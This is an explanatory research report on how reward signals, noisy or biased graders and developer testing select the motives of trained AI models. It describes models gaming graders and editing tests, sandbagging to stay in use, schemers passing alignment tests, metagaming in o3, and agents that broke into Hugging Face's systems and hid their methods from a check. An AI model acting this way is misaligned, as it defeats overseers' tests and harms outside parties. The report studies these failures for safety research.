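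Only one of these experiments included two policies that earned exactly the same reward. Each question had a year, and the three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The fine-tuning examples contained these policies in the proportions 80%, 15% and 5%. RL on questions from 2025 rewards the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. Bayes' rule would preserve their three-to-one ratio, so the 2025 policy could reach at most 75%. It reached 81%, which is consistent with policy gradient widening an initial lead, although a slight imbalance left by the fine-tuning could also explain the difference.

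A second round of RL, on questions from 2026, broke the tie, and the 2026 policy rose to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the policies answered them. Barzdukas and colleagues had in mind a deceptive model that behaves well only on tasks that seem to date from before its training ended. Developers might keep training such a model on recent tasks, and it might respond each time by moving its cut-off date forward.

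However, the experiment does not require the model to plan or deceive. The researchers chose the policies, which are patterns of answering and refusing. Barzdukas and colleagues removed the labels in one version and the names in another, but found it hard to make the set-up more natural in every respect at once. Geodesic also calls these models synthetic and hopes for more realistic examples.

### Insecure code and the request that comes with it

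Fine-tuning can also bring out a disposition that the researchers did not build in. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. They asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. On a wider set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the eight questions, and neither did a copy fine-tuned on secure code.

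Another control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. This almost completely prevented the misaligned answers, so those answers depended on the context in which the model learned to write the code.

A likelihood ratio helps explain this. Suppose a malicious assistant would slip a flaw into ordinary code half the time, while a well-meaning one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. Each flawed program then favours malice by a factor of 50, or 5.6 bits. If the user has asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, and the example favours neither. On this view, the original examples were strong evidence for malice over good intent.

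If each of the 6,000 examples had carried anything like 5.6 bits, the model should have become malicious almost all the time, but most of its answers remained normal. This is probably because it could fit the examples in other ways, such as by writing insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behaving as before. The fine-tuned model probably learned some mixture of these solutions. Its misaligned answers show that its behaviour changed in new settings, but they are weak evidence of a stable motive.

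Inoculation prompting uses the same effect deliberately. Developers who have to train on flawed data add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with replies written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without an added instruction, a model learns both habits. When the training prompts included an instruction that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still replied in English once that instruction was removed. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit.

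The method also works in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned in other ways. When a line added to the prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the final misalignment fell by 75–90%, even though the models still cheated in more than 99% of cases. So two training runs can reward nearly the same actions and produce models that behave very differently in other situations.

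Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable lets developers influence how it generalises without first finding every flaw in their training tasks. It doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour, though, and a model that learned to cheat this way may do so again when a later prompt contains a similar statement.

### Rewards that carry no information

A reward that carries no information about the task can still change a model. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or nothing from random rewards, so the improvement depended on the starting model.

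Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, even though the upward and downward pushes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues traced this effect to clipping, a common safeguard in policy-gradient training that limits how far a batch of updates can change each token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise to 0.024, after which rewards stop pushing it up but penalties can still push it down. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the upper limit never restrains it. On average, training therefore makes the model's usual behavior more likely.

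One of this Qwen model's common habits was to work through a problem by writing computer code, which it could not run. It did this in about 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards, and answers with code were more often correct. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model's performance, which supports their explanation.

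Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), that Qwen had already seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It never did so for problems published after its release. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily on these problems, but random rewards did not.

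The two explanations are compatible. Clipping can explain how random rewards strengthen existing habits, and memorised problems can explain why stronger habits led to so many correct answers on this test. The arithmetic experiment suggests that a model needs an informative reward to improve at problems it hasn't already learned to solve. Neither study tested whether a model's motives can change without an informative reward, but a motive that already drives most of its attempts might become more common in the same way as Qwen's habit of writing code.

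## How noisy labels and mistaken evaluators weaken selection

Most real rewards are more accurate than chance but still contain errors. Tests contain mistakes, and people who compare two answers misread them or get tired. How much these errors weaken selection depends mainly on whether they are random (label noise) or follow a pattern the model can learn (evaluator error).

### Random mistakes

Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whatever the attempt. The recorded verdict then carries at most

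$$1-H(e)\ \text{bits}$$

about the correct one, where $H$ is the entropy formula for pass-or-fail rewards. A verdict that could have carried 1 bit carries 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%, 0.19 bits at 25% and nothing at 50%.

Training often has to separate close alternatives, such as a habit that passes 51% of the time and one that passes 50%. Random errors pull pass rates towards one half, so if each label has probability $e$ of being wrong, the gap between the two rates shrinks to $1-2e$ times its original size. The number of observations needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so $n$ noisy labels are worth about $n(1-2e)^2$ clean ones. At a 10% error rate, 100 noisy labels are worth about 64 clean ones, and at 25% they are worth about 25.

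That rule assumes pass rates near one half. Noise weakens selection far more when both alternatives nearly always pass. The schemer described earlier slips once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves like an honest model. With clean labels, about 7,000 rewarded attempts favour the honest model by ten bits. If 10% of verdicts are wrong at random, the honest model passes 90% of the time and the schemer 89.92%, and reaching ten bits takes about two million attempts.

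Random errors also slow the policy gradient. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, explain the size of the effect. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

With symmetric errors, $J$ is $1-2e$. In theory, learning slows as $J$ falls, stops at zero and runs backwards below zero.

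Some models tolerate a lot of noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. By the squared rule, each label was worth 4% of a clean one, yet a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. This is less surprising because a model that can already do the mathematics seems to need few bits. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the number of training steps is fixed or a KL penalty holds the model near its starting point.

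A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this with a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. One correction replaces each reward $\tilde R$ with $(\tilde R-0.1)/0.7$, so a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. Right answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Models trained with the corrected rewards performed nearly as well as those trained with clean ones. The correction removes the bias but can't recover the information lost to wrong verdicts.

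### What agreement between annotators measures

For human preferences, nobody has a list of correct answers from which to calculate $e$, so developers measure how often annotators agree. The people who compared outputs for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each of two annotators errs independently with probability $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate $a$ is therefore $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which rearranges to

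$$(1-2e)^2 = 2a-1.$$

Under this model, 73% agreement implies that labels are wrong 16% of the time, and each label provides 46% as much information as an error-free one for telling close alternatives apart.

Agreement between evaluators depends heavily on the task. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had two people judge whether 200 answers to mathematics problems matched the known solutions, and they agreed on every one. Xin considers this level of agreement suspiciously high, since some of the answers were hard to compare. But deciding whether one half equals 0.5 is easier than deciding which of two essays is better.

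Evaluators can disagree without anyone being mistaken. If 84% of people prefer short answers and 16% prefer long ones, two people chosen at random agree 73% of the time, though nobody has misjudged anything. More labels would measure this split more precisely but wouldn't make the minority wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites research that found systematic disagreement, beyond mere noise, when people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Evaluators can also agree and be wrong, as when they all trust a confident tone.

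*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined an open reward model trained on 160,800 human comparisons. In 26% of the pairs, the reward model scored the answer the human had rejected above the one the human had chosen. A separate language model agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the human's choice both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where it contradicted that choice both times. The labels in the second group may be wrong or ambiguous, or the two models may make the same mistake about what people wanted. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to ambiguous entries.

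### Judgements that share their mistakes

The calculations so far treat each error as independent of the others. When a run makes $m$ attempts at each problem and the errors on the same problem have correlation $r$, an average over them varies more than it would if they were independent. The effective sample size, which this time corrects for overlap instead of uneven weights, is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r},$$

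where $N$ is the total number of judgements. Schulman's mathematics run had 320,000 attempts, with 32 at each problem. If $r$ were 0.2, the divisor would be 7.2 and the effective number about 44,000. The 32 verdicts on a problem would be worth 4.4 independent ones, and no number of further attempts could raise this above 5. Adding problems would help much more than adding attempts.

The value of 0.2 is an illustration. Xin measured the correlation in 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model and found 0.53, which makes eight verdicts equivalent to 1.70 independent ones. At that correlation, Schulman's 320,000 attempts would count as about 18,000 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units attached and 0.69 for answers containing square roots, probably because a checker that can't read one form of a square root fails on it in all eight answers. A preliminary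 figure for a larger model was 0.66.

These measurements overstate how much one error causes another. Errors are more common on hard problems, so they are correlated overall even if the errors on any given problem are independent. Xin does not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of one error on another.

Correlated errors can also do less harm to policy gradient than the formula suggests, because a checker that wrongly rejects all 32 programs leaves the weights unchanged. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that reversing a single verdict in a group that all passed or all failed creates a difference where none existed, and the model then learns from it.

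Developers who use language models as judges often combine several, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, whose votes were worth 3.5 independent ones.

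If the same mistake affects an entire dataset, $m$ in the formula is the number of labels. Even a correlation of 0.01 across all 320,000 verdicts would reduce them to the equivalent of 100 independent verdicts, and doubling the dataset would add almost nothing.

### Feedback as a channel of limited capacity

Errors that every evaluator always makes don't average out as labels accumulate. They direct selection toward a different target, whereas random errors only weaken it. If annotators always prefer a confident answer to a correct but hesitant one, a million comparisons measure that preference more precisely than a hundred do, so training on the larger dataset selects more accurately for confidence.

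Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, tries to put a number on what feedback can't convey. In this model, a person compresses what they want into a judgement and then expresses the judgement as feedback. The capacity $C$ is the information that survives the tighter of these two stages. If there are $M$ equally likely things the person might want, and an action suited to one is wrong for all the others, then by a standard result called Fano's inequality the system errs with a probability of at least

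$$1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M},$$

with $C$ in bits. With 1,024 possible wants and a capacity of 4 bits, the system errs at least half the time. Reducing the error to 10% would require a capacity of at least 8 bits.

The number of labels doesn't appear in this bound, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't overcome it. That conclusion depends on the model's setup, in which each label concerns a newly drawn want and the system has to act on that one piece of feedback. Ten people giving independent feedback on the same want could together convey up to ten times as much as one person. The conclusion does hold for information that people lose in the same way each time. For example, if reviewers can't see a particular security flaw, a million of them convey no more about it than one does.

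Cao also proves an upper bound, which resembles the accuracy guarantee for short updates. The true error is at most the error in training plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $D$ measures how far training moved the distribution over models from its prior. On average, $D$ is at most $nC$ plus some other terms, so the same capacity limits both bounds. But $D$ can then grow as fast as the dataset. If it does, the penalty never falls below $\sqrt{C/2}$, with $C$ in nats, and at a capacity of 2 nats it reaches 1, where the bound no longer says anything.

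The two bounds apply to the same error only if the training data come from the artificial mixture of wants used in the proof, the samples are independent, and the feedback channel has no memory. Cao measures no capacities and runs no experiments, so the suggestion that strong training fits quirks of the feedback once it has used up the useful signal is an interpretation, though experiments on reward models have found something like it.

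### Optimising against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a true reward they could measure cheaply, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then selected against a proxy and recorded the true score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

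$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. In both cases, the true reward rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy's score keeps climbing. By these formulas, the true reward falls back to the starting model's level at four times the peak's divergence for best-of-$n$, and at about 7.4 times for RL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

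Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same true reward, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimised.

Random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both with bell-shaped distributions. Among outputs whose proxy score is a given amount above average, the true reward is above average by the fraction

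$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of that amount. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the selection goes to waste, but selecting harder still increases the true reward. A decline requires either another kind of error or noise with a different distribution.

A KL penalty can give little protection against heavy-tailed noise, in which enormous errors occur now and then. Suppose ordinary replies have bell-shaped proxy scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a worthless reply that the model writes once in a million times mistakenly scores 10,000. Raising that reply's frequency to one in a thousand adds 10 points to the average proxy score and uses only 0.006 nats of KL divergence. The same divergence applied to ordinary replies could add at most 0.11 points, so a small divergence raises the average most by making the worthless reply more common.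 Sampling may still protect the model, since a run of 320,000 attempts has only about a 27% chance of producing such a reply even once at its original frequency.

Later work has largely confirmed the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Discouraging long answers, which these methods are known to favor, didn't stop the decline.

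Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data, which the 2022 study had left open. They model replies as having independent bell-shaped rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

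where $p$ is the chance that a reply seen in the comparisons is also a candidate answer to a new prompt. Even if $p$ is 1, 300,000 comparisons support only about 13 nats, or 19 bits, of useful selection per prompt. Moving the model further adds no true reward and gives errors more room.

The proof for the number of comparisons starts from the fact that labels give no information about replies outside the comparisons. A system can therefore do no better than pick the highest-reward reply among those compared, of which there are at most $2M$. The highest of $k$ normally distributed values grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln k}$.

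In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak true reward followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The trend persisted when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. By the squared rule, labels this noisy are equivalent to about a tenth as many clean ones. Under the square-root law, losing nine-tenths of 300,000 comparisons lowers the attainable gain by only about 10%. Aouad and colleagues tested selection and reweighting of sampled replies, so their law still needs testing on models trained by RL.

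### Errors that training can find

Whether a systematic error ruins training depends on whether the model can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues with deliberately broken checkers. When the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger "python", the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. The damage was greater when the model used the trigger more often at the start of training and when the trigger added more reward, as one would expect from a policy gradient.

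The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to approve any text that opened like reasoning, and after training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". But a model doesn't always learn to exploit a systematic flaw. In another study in the survey, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by 8 points without changing accuracy on proper tests, and the share of wrong programs that passed the incomplete tests did not grow over 800 steps.

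Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some wrong rewards are harmless or even helpful. A bad output that scores too high usually does no harm as long as its score is still below average, because policy gradient won't make the output more likely. Errors on outputs that the model almost never writes also have little effect.

An error can help when it gives a mediocre output a low score. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a much more common mediocre one deserves 0.8, and everything else deserves −1. With accurate rewards, the mediocre answer becomes more likely first and delays the best one, as proper work delayed cheating in Geodesic's model. Shang and colleagues show that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If the mediocre answer wrongly receives −1, the model learns the best one without this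 delay.

A small Qwen model that had to satisfy two formatting rules at once showed a similar effect. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each rule could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success taught it both. When the rules were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

The theorems cover only a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple kind of model. In the proof, an error is guaranteed to be harmless if the output's starting probability is below a threshold. That threshold shrinks exponentially with training time, so a hack that is rare enough to be harmless in a short run may not be in a long one. Shang and colleagues also used their categories to modify the usual accuracy score for reward models. The modified score predicted the results of training better on the whole, but its correlation with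 those results stayed below 0.4.

### When mistakes favour pleasing the evaluator

Predictable mistakes in evaluation help distinguish between models with different motives. Suppose that in 2% of the episodes in a run like Schulman's, a model can earn the reward only by hacking, for example by writing a program that recognises the test and prints the expected output. A model with the intended motivation refuses to hack and fails, while a model that wants to please the evaluator predicts what the evaluator will accept and passes. Both models always pass the other episodes.

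This is the earlier case of faulty tests at twice the error rate, so each rewarded episode favours pleasing the evaluator by $\log_2(1/0.98)$, or 0.029 bits. Ten bits take about 340 episodes, of which only about seven involve the hack, and the whole run supplies thousands:

| Evaluator's mistakes | Bits favouring the motive of pleasing the evaluator |
|---|---|
| 2% of verdicts wrong at random | 0 |
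| 2% of episodes reward the hack | 9,300 |
| The same, with 10% of all verdicts also reversed at random | 600 |
| The same again, with a correlation of 0.2 within each problem | about 80 |

Random mistakes reduce both models' rewards equally, so they favour neither. Noise and correlation remove more than 99% of the information in the rewards for the hack, but the remaining 80 bits are still well above the 17 or so needed to raise a motive's probability from 0.1% to 99%. Collecting more episodes of the same kind would only add evidence for the wrong motive.

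An error rate of 2% is realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 13 leading models exploited the automatic graders of their tasks in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Securing the environments cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success at the tasks. But if training rewarded a hack in 0.8% of episodes, a run of 320,000 episodes with no other errors would still provide about 3,700 bits in favour of the evaluator-pleaser.

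These figures describe what an ideal observer could infer from the rewards, but policy gradient can reinforce the hack only after the model tries it. The run includes 6,400 attempts at the faulty problems, so a model that hacks once in a thousand of them would do so about six times even if training never raised the rate. Each hack would probably be the only success in its group of 32 attempts. GRPO, a common form of policy gradient, divides each advantage by the standard deviation within the group, so a lone success gets a normalized advantage about 5.6 times as large as a success in a group where half the attempts pass.

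The push may also strengthen something narrower than a wish to please the evaluator, such as a habit of printing the expected output on one kind of problem. Varied mistakes favour the wish to please more than repeated mistakes do, much as varied environments favour general motives in *Physics of RL*, but only if the model can predict the mistakes.

Making mistakes less predictable can help, depending on how much reward the model gets for honest work. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because answering correctly brought more reward. A hack that works half the time is still worth trying on a problem where the model would otherwise get no reward.

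Occasional accurate grading only partly offsets the effects of a broken checker. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the broken checker with a correct one every ten steps, models that would have stalled learned slowly instead. Preventing collapse required a correct checker every two steps, and the models still kept producing the trigger.

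## Selection by developers and evidence from released models

Reward selects a model's motives during training, and the developer selects them again afterwards by testing the model and then releasing it, training it further or discarding it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. This second selection supplies very few bits, but they can favour one motive over another when both earn the same reward.

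### The bits in a choice between candidates

Picking one of $k$ candidate models has $k$ possible outcomes, so a developer's choice supplies at most $\log_2 k$ bits. For 20 candidates that is 4.3 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many candidates. The rewards in Schulman's mathematics run could supply up to 320,000 bits. But a developer can choose using evidence that never enters the reward, such as the model's behaviour in situations absent from training, its written reasoning or its internal activity. In the coding example, a few tasks with no tests and no grader might distinguish a model whose goal is to help from one whose goal is a high score, even after thousands of ordinary problems had failed to distinguish them.

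Developers can select only from the models they have trained, so the number of candidates limits what selection can achieve, even with a perfect test. If one training run in a hundred produces the intended motive, 20 runs have only an 18% chance of producing it at least once.

Real tests also misclassify some models. Suppose that 10% of candidates are aligned, meaning that they have the intended motives, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who retrains from scratch until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one, after five or six runs on average. Since 18% of candidates pass, the test applies $\log_2(1/0.18)$, or 2.5 bits, of selection. If we split the KL divergence as before, only 0.7 of those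 bits change the mix of motives. The other 1.7 favour passing models over failing ones with the same motives, and nearly all of that comes from selecting the misaligned models that happen to pass.

Selection helps much less when aligned candidates are rarer and the test is weaker. If 1% of candidates are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. In the 10% example, a second test of the same accuracy would raise the chance from 50% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Tests with shared blind spots would add less, as happened with Kohli's panel of judges.

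All of this assumes that each retraining is an independent draw, but candidates usually come from the same company, the same base model and similar methods. At the opposite extreme, there is a 10% chance that the company's whole approach works and every candidate is aligned, and otherwise none is. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If one candidate fails before another passes, the chance that the passing one is aligned falls to 10%, and after two failures it falls to about 1%. A developer who keeps retraining will eventually get a pass, but will have an aligned model only 10% of the time. A failed test is therefore evidence against the method as well as the model, and changing the method may be more useful than retraining with the same one.

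### Training on the test

Instead of saving the test for the end, the developer could add a penalty for failing it to the training objective. If a small change to the weights would let a misaligned model pass while staying misaligned, gradient descent will probably make that change. All 1,000 candidates then pass, but only 100 of them are aligned, so the aligned share of passing models stays at 10%. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the path that gradient descent takes. But the same test can provide 3.2 bits of evidence per passing model when the developer uses it to reject candidates, and none when the developer trains on it.

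There is a serious case on the other side. For any way of training, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, but it may raise the second. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, which is still better than the 50% from retraining. This could happen early in training, when a model is too weak to fake good behaviour, provided that motives tend to persist once formed. Training on the test also makes more sense for a developer who can afford only one or two runs, because the resulting models would most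 likely fail a test that had been kept out of training, leaving the company with nothing to release.

Some tests do harm in either role, such as one that favours models that confess to few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with minor faults admits them and fails, while a dishonest model admits nothing and passes. The first factor is then below 1, and the developer would do better to keep the first model it trained. Both sides of this dispute assume their numbers. Measuring the two factors would require many complete training runs of models whose motives the developer already knew.

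### How repeated use wears out a test

A test that isn't used in the reward still becomes less informative as developers reuse it to choose between models, partly because some candidates score well by luck. If 20 candidates all behave well 90% of the time and the developer tests each one on 100 scenarios, the best score will be about 95%. Choosing the candidate with that score looks like an improvement, but it behaves no better than the others.

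More of the loss comes from developers changing their training in response to test results, so that the tests still shape the model, but more slowly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that developers who repeatedly find bad motives may end up training on material similar to their tests. That could give a model a separate drive to behave well in tests, or make it better at recognising them, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Monitoring after release has the same weakness. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI point out that developers turn the misbehaviour they catch in live use into new tests, then improve their models' scores on those tests. This process misses misbehaviour that occurs only when the model correctly believes nobody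 is watching, so that misbehaviour may persist through repeated rounds.

A model that wants to be released has a reason to pass developers' tests, whatever its other goals. Developers can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out. A schemer declines, because accepting would prevent its release. Suppose that 60% of candidates are reward-seekers, 20% are schemers and 20% have the intended motives, and that the test catches nine in ten reward-seekers and no other models. Among the models that pass, 13% are reward-seekers, while schemers and intended models make up about 43% each. The test has applied 1.1 bits of selection and more than doubled the shares of intended models and schemers by the same factor.

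Schemers can still slip up in tests, as they can in training. Measurements of a network's internal activity are also harder to fool on purpose than tests of behaviour, because a model has little deliberate control over how its computations look. These measurements can fail by accident, though, for example when a developer has trained against them too often.

### Reasoning about graders in frontier models

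Most evidence about which motives arise in real training comes from the reasoning models write before they act. *Physics of RL* cites an appendix to a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI for a case of reward-seeking reasoning that emerged without anyone building it in. The study, by Schoen and colleagues, included checkpoints from the o3 capabilities run that Højmark and colleagues later used.

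Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same run to find out where the reasoning came from. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, although the run didn't train on alignment scenarios. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. A broader kind of reasoning, which they call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. It covers any grading, reward or oversight outside the story in the prompt. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the increase wasn't a by-product of longer reasoning.

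Metagaming also varied with incentives. In one question-and-answer test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would stop its release, and it reasoned about being evaluated considerably more as the run went on. There was no such increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would stop the release.

The model did not necessarily behave worse as training went on. In a scenario that tests whether a model lies to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it began. Successful reward hacking across the training environments stayed very low. A model that reasons at length about its grader can misbehave because it guesses wrongly what the grader wants.

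The alignment training that followed had very uneven effects. These are the rates at the end of the capabilities run and in the o3 that OpenAI released:

| Scenario | Samples with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Underperforming to stay in use | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

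Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the first scenario learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to mention its grader. The same doubt applies to newer models. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies to the public.

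The belief-changing method of Højmark and colleagues doesn't depend on what the model writes about its motives. Besides the broken promises described at the start of this report, they tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints on fabricated documents that gave opposite preferences to two authorities, drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Across 14 coding evaluations, copies of later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed little over the run, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more suggestible. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and patchy on the others.

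They also tried the method on two open models that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained by RL on coding tasks, where both learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference in one style choice rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The fabricated documents never mentioned the cheats, so the effect of rewarding cheating had spread to a choice where cheating didn't help. This is better evidence for a general motive than a high rate of cheating would be.

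The method has two weaknesses. When Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please users, it still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations, which they attribute to that model's training. They also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret.

Some evidence also comes from Anthropic's models. A monitor of internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers pushed the network's activity away from its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that part of that reward had depended on this representation.

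### The Hugging Face incident and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, with AI systems doing much of the reading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Because of an oversight in the test, many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete, so honest work would have earned them nothing. In this situation, motives that produce the same behaviour on ordinary tasks lead to different behaviour.

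Reward-seeking fits most of what the agents did, including their efforts to hide their methods from a check that OpenAI had not set up. It fits less well with the finding that some agents risked their own scores on experiments to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own grade would have had little reason to do this unless it expected to use the information itself. About 700 agents joined the attack, but they read one another's messages and many were copies of the same model, so they provide far less evidence about what training produces than 700 independent observations would.

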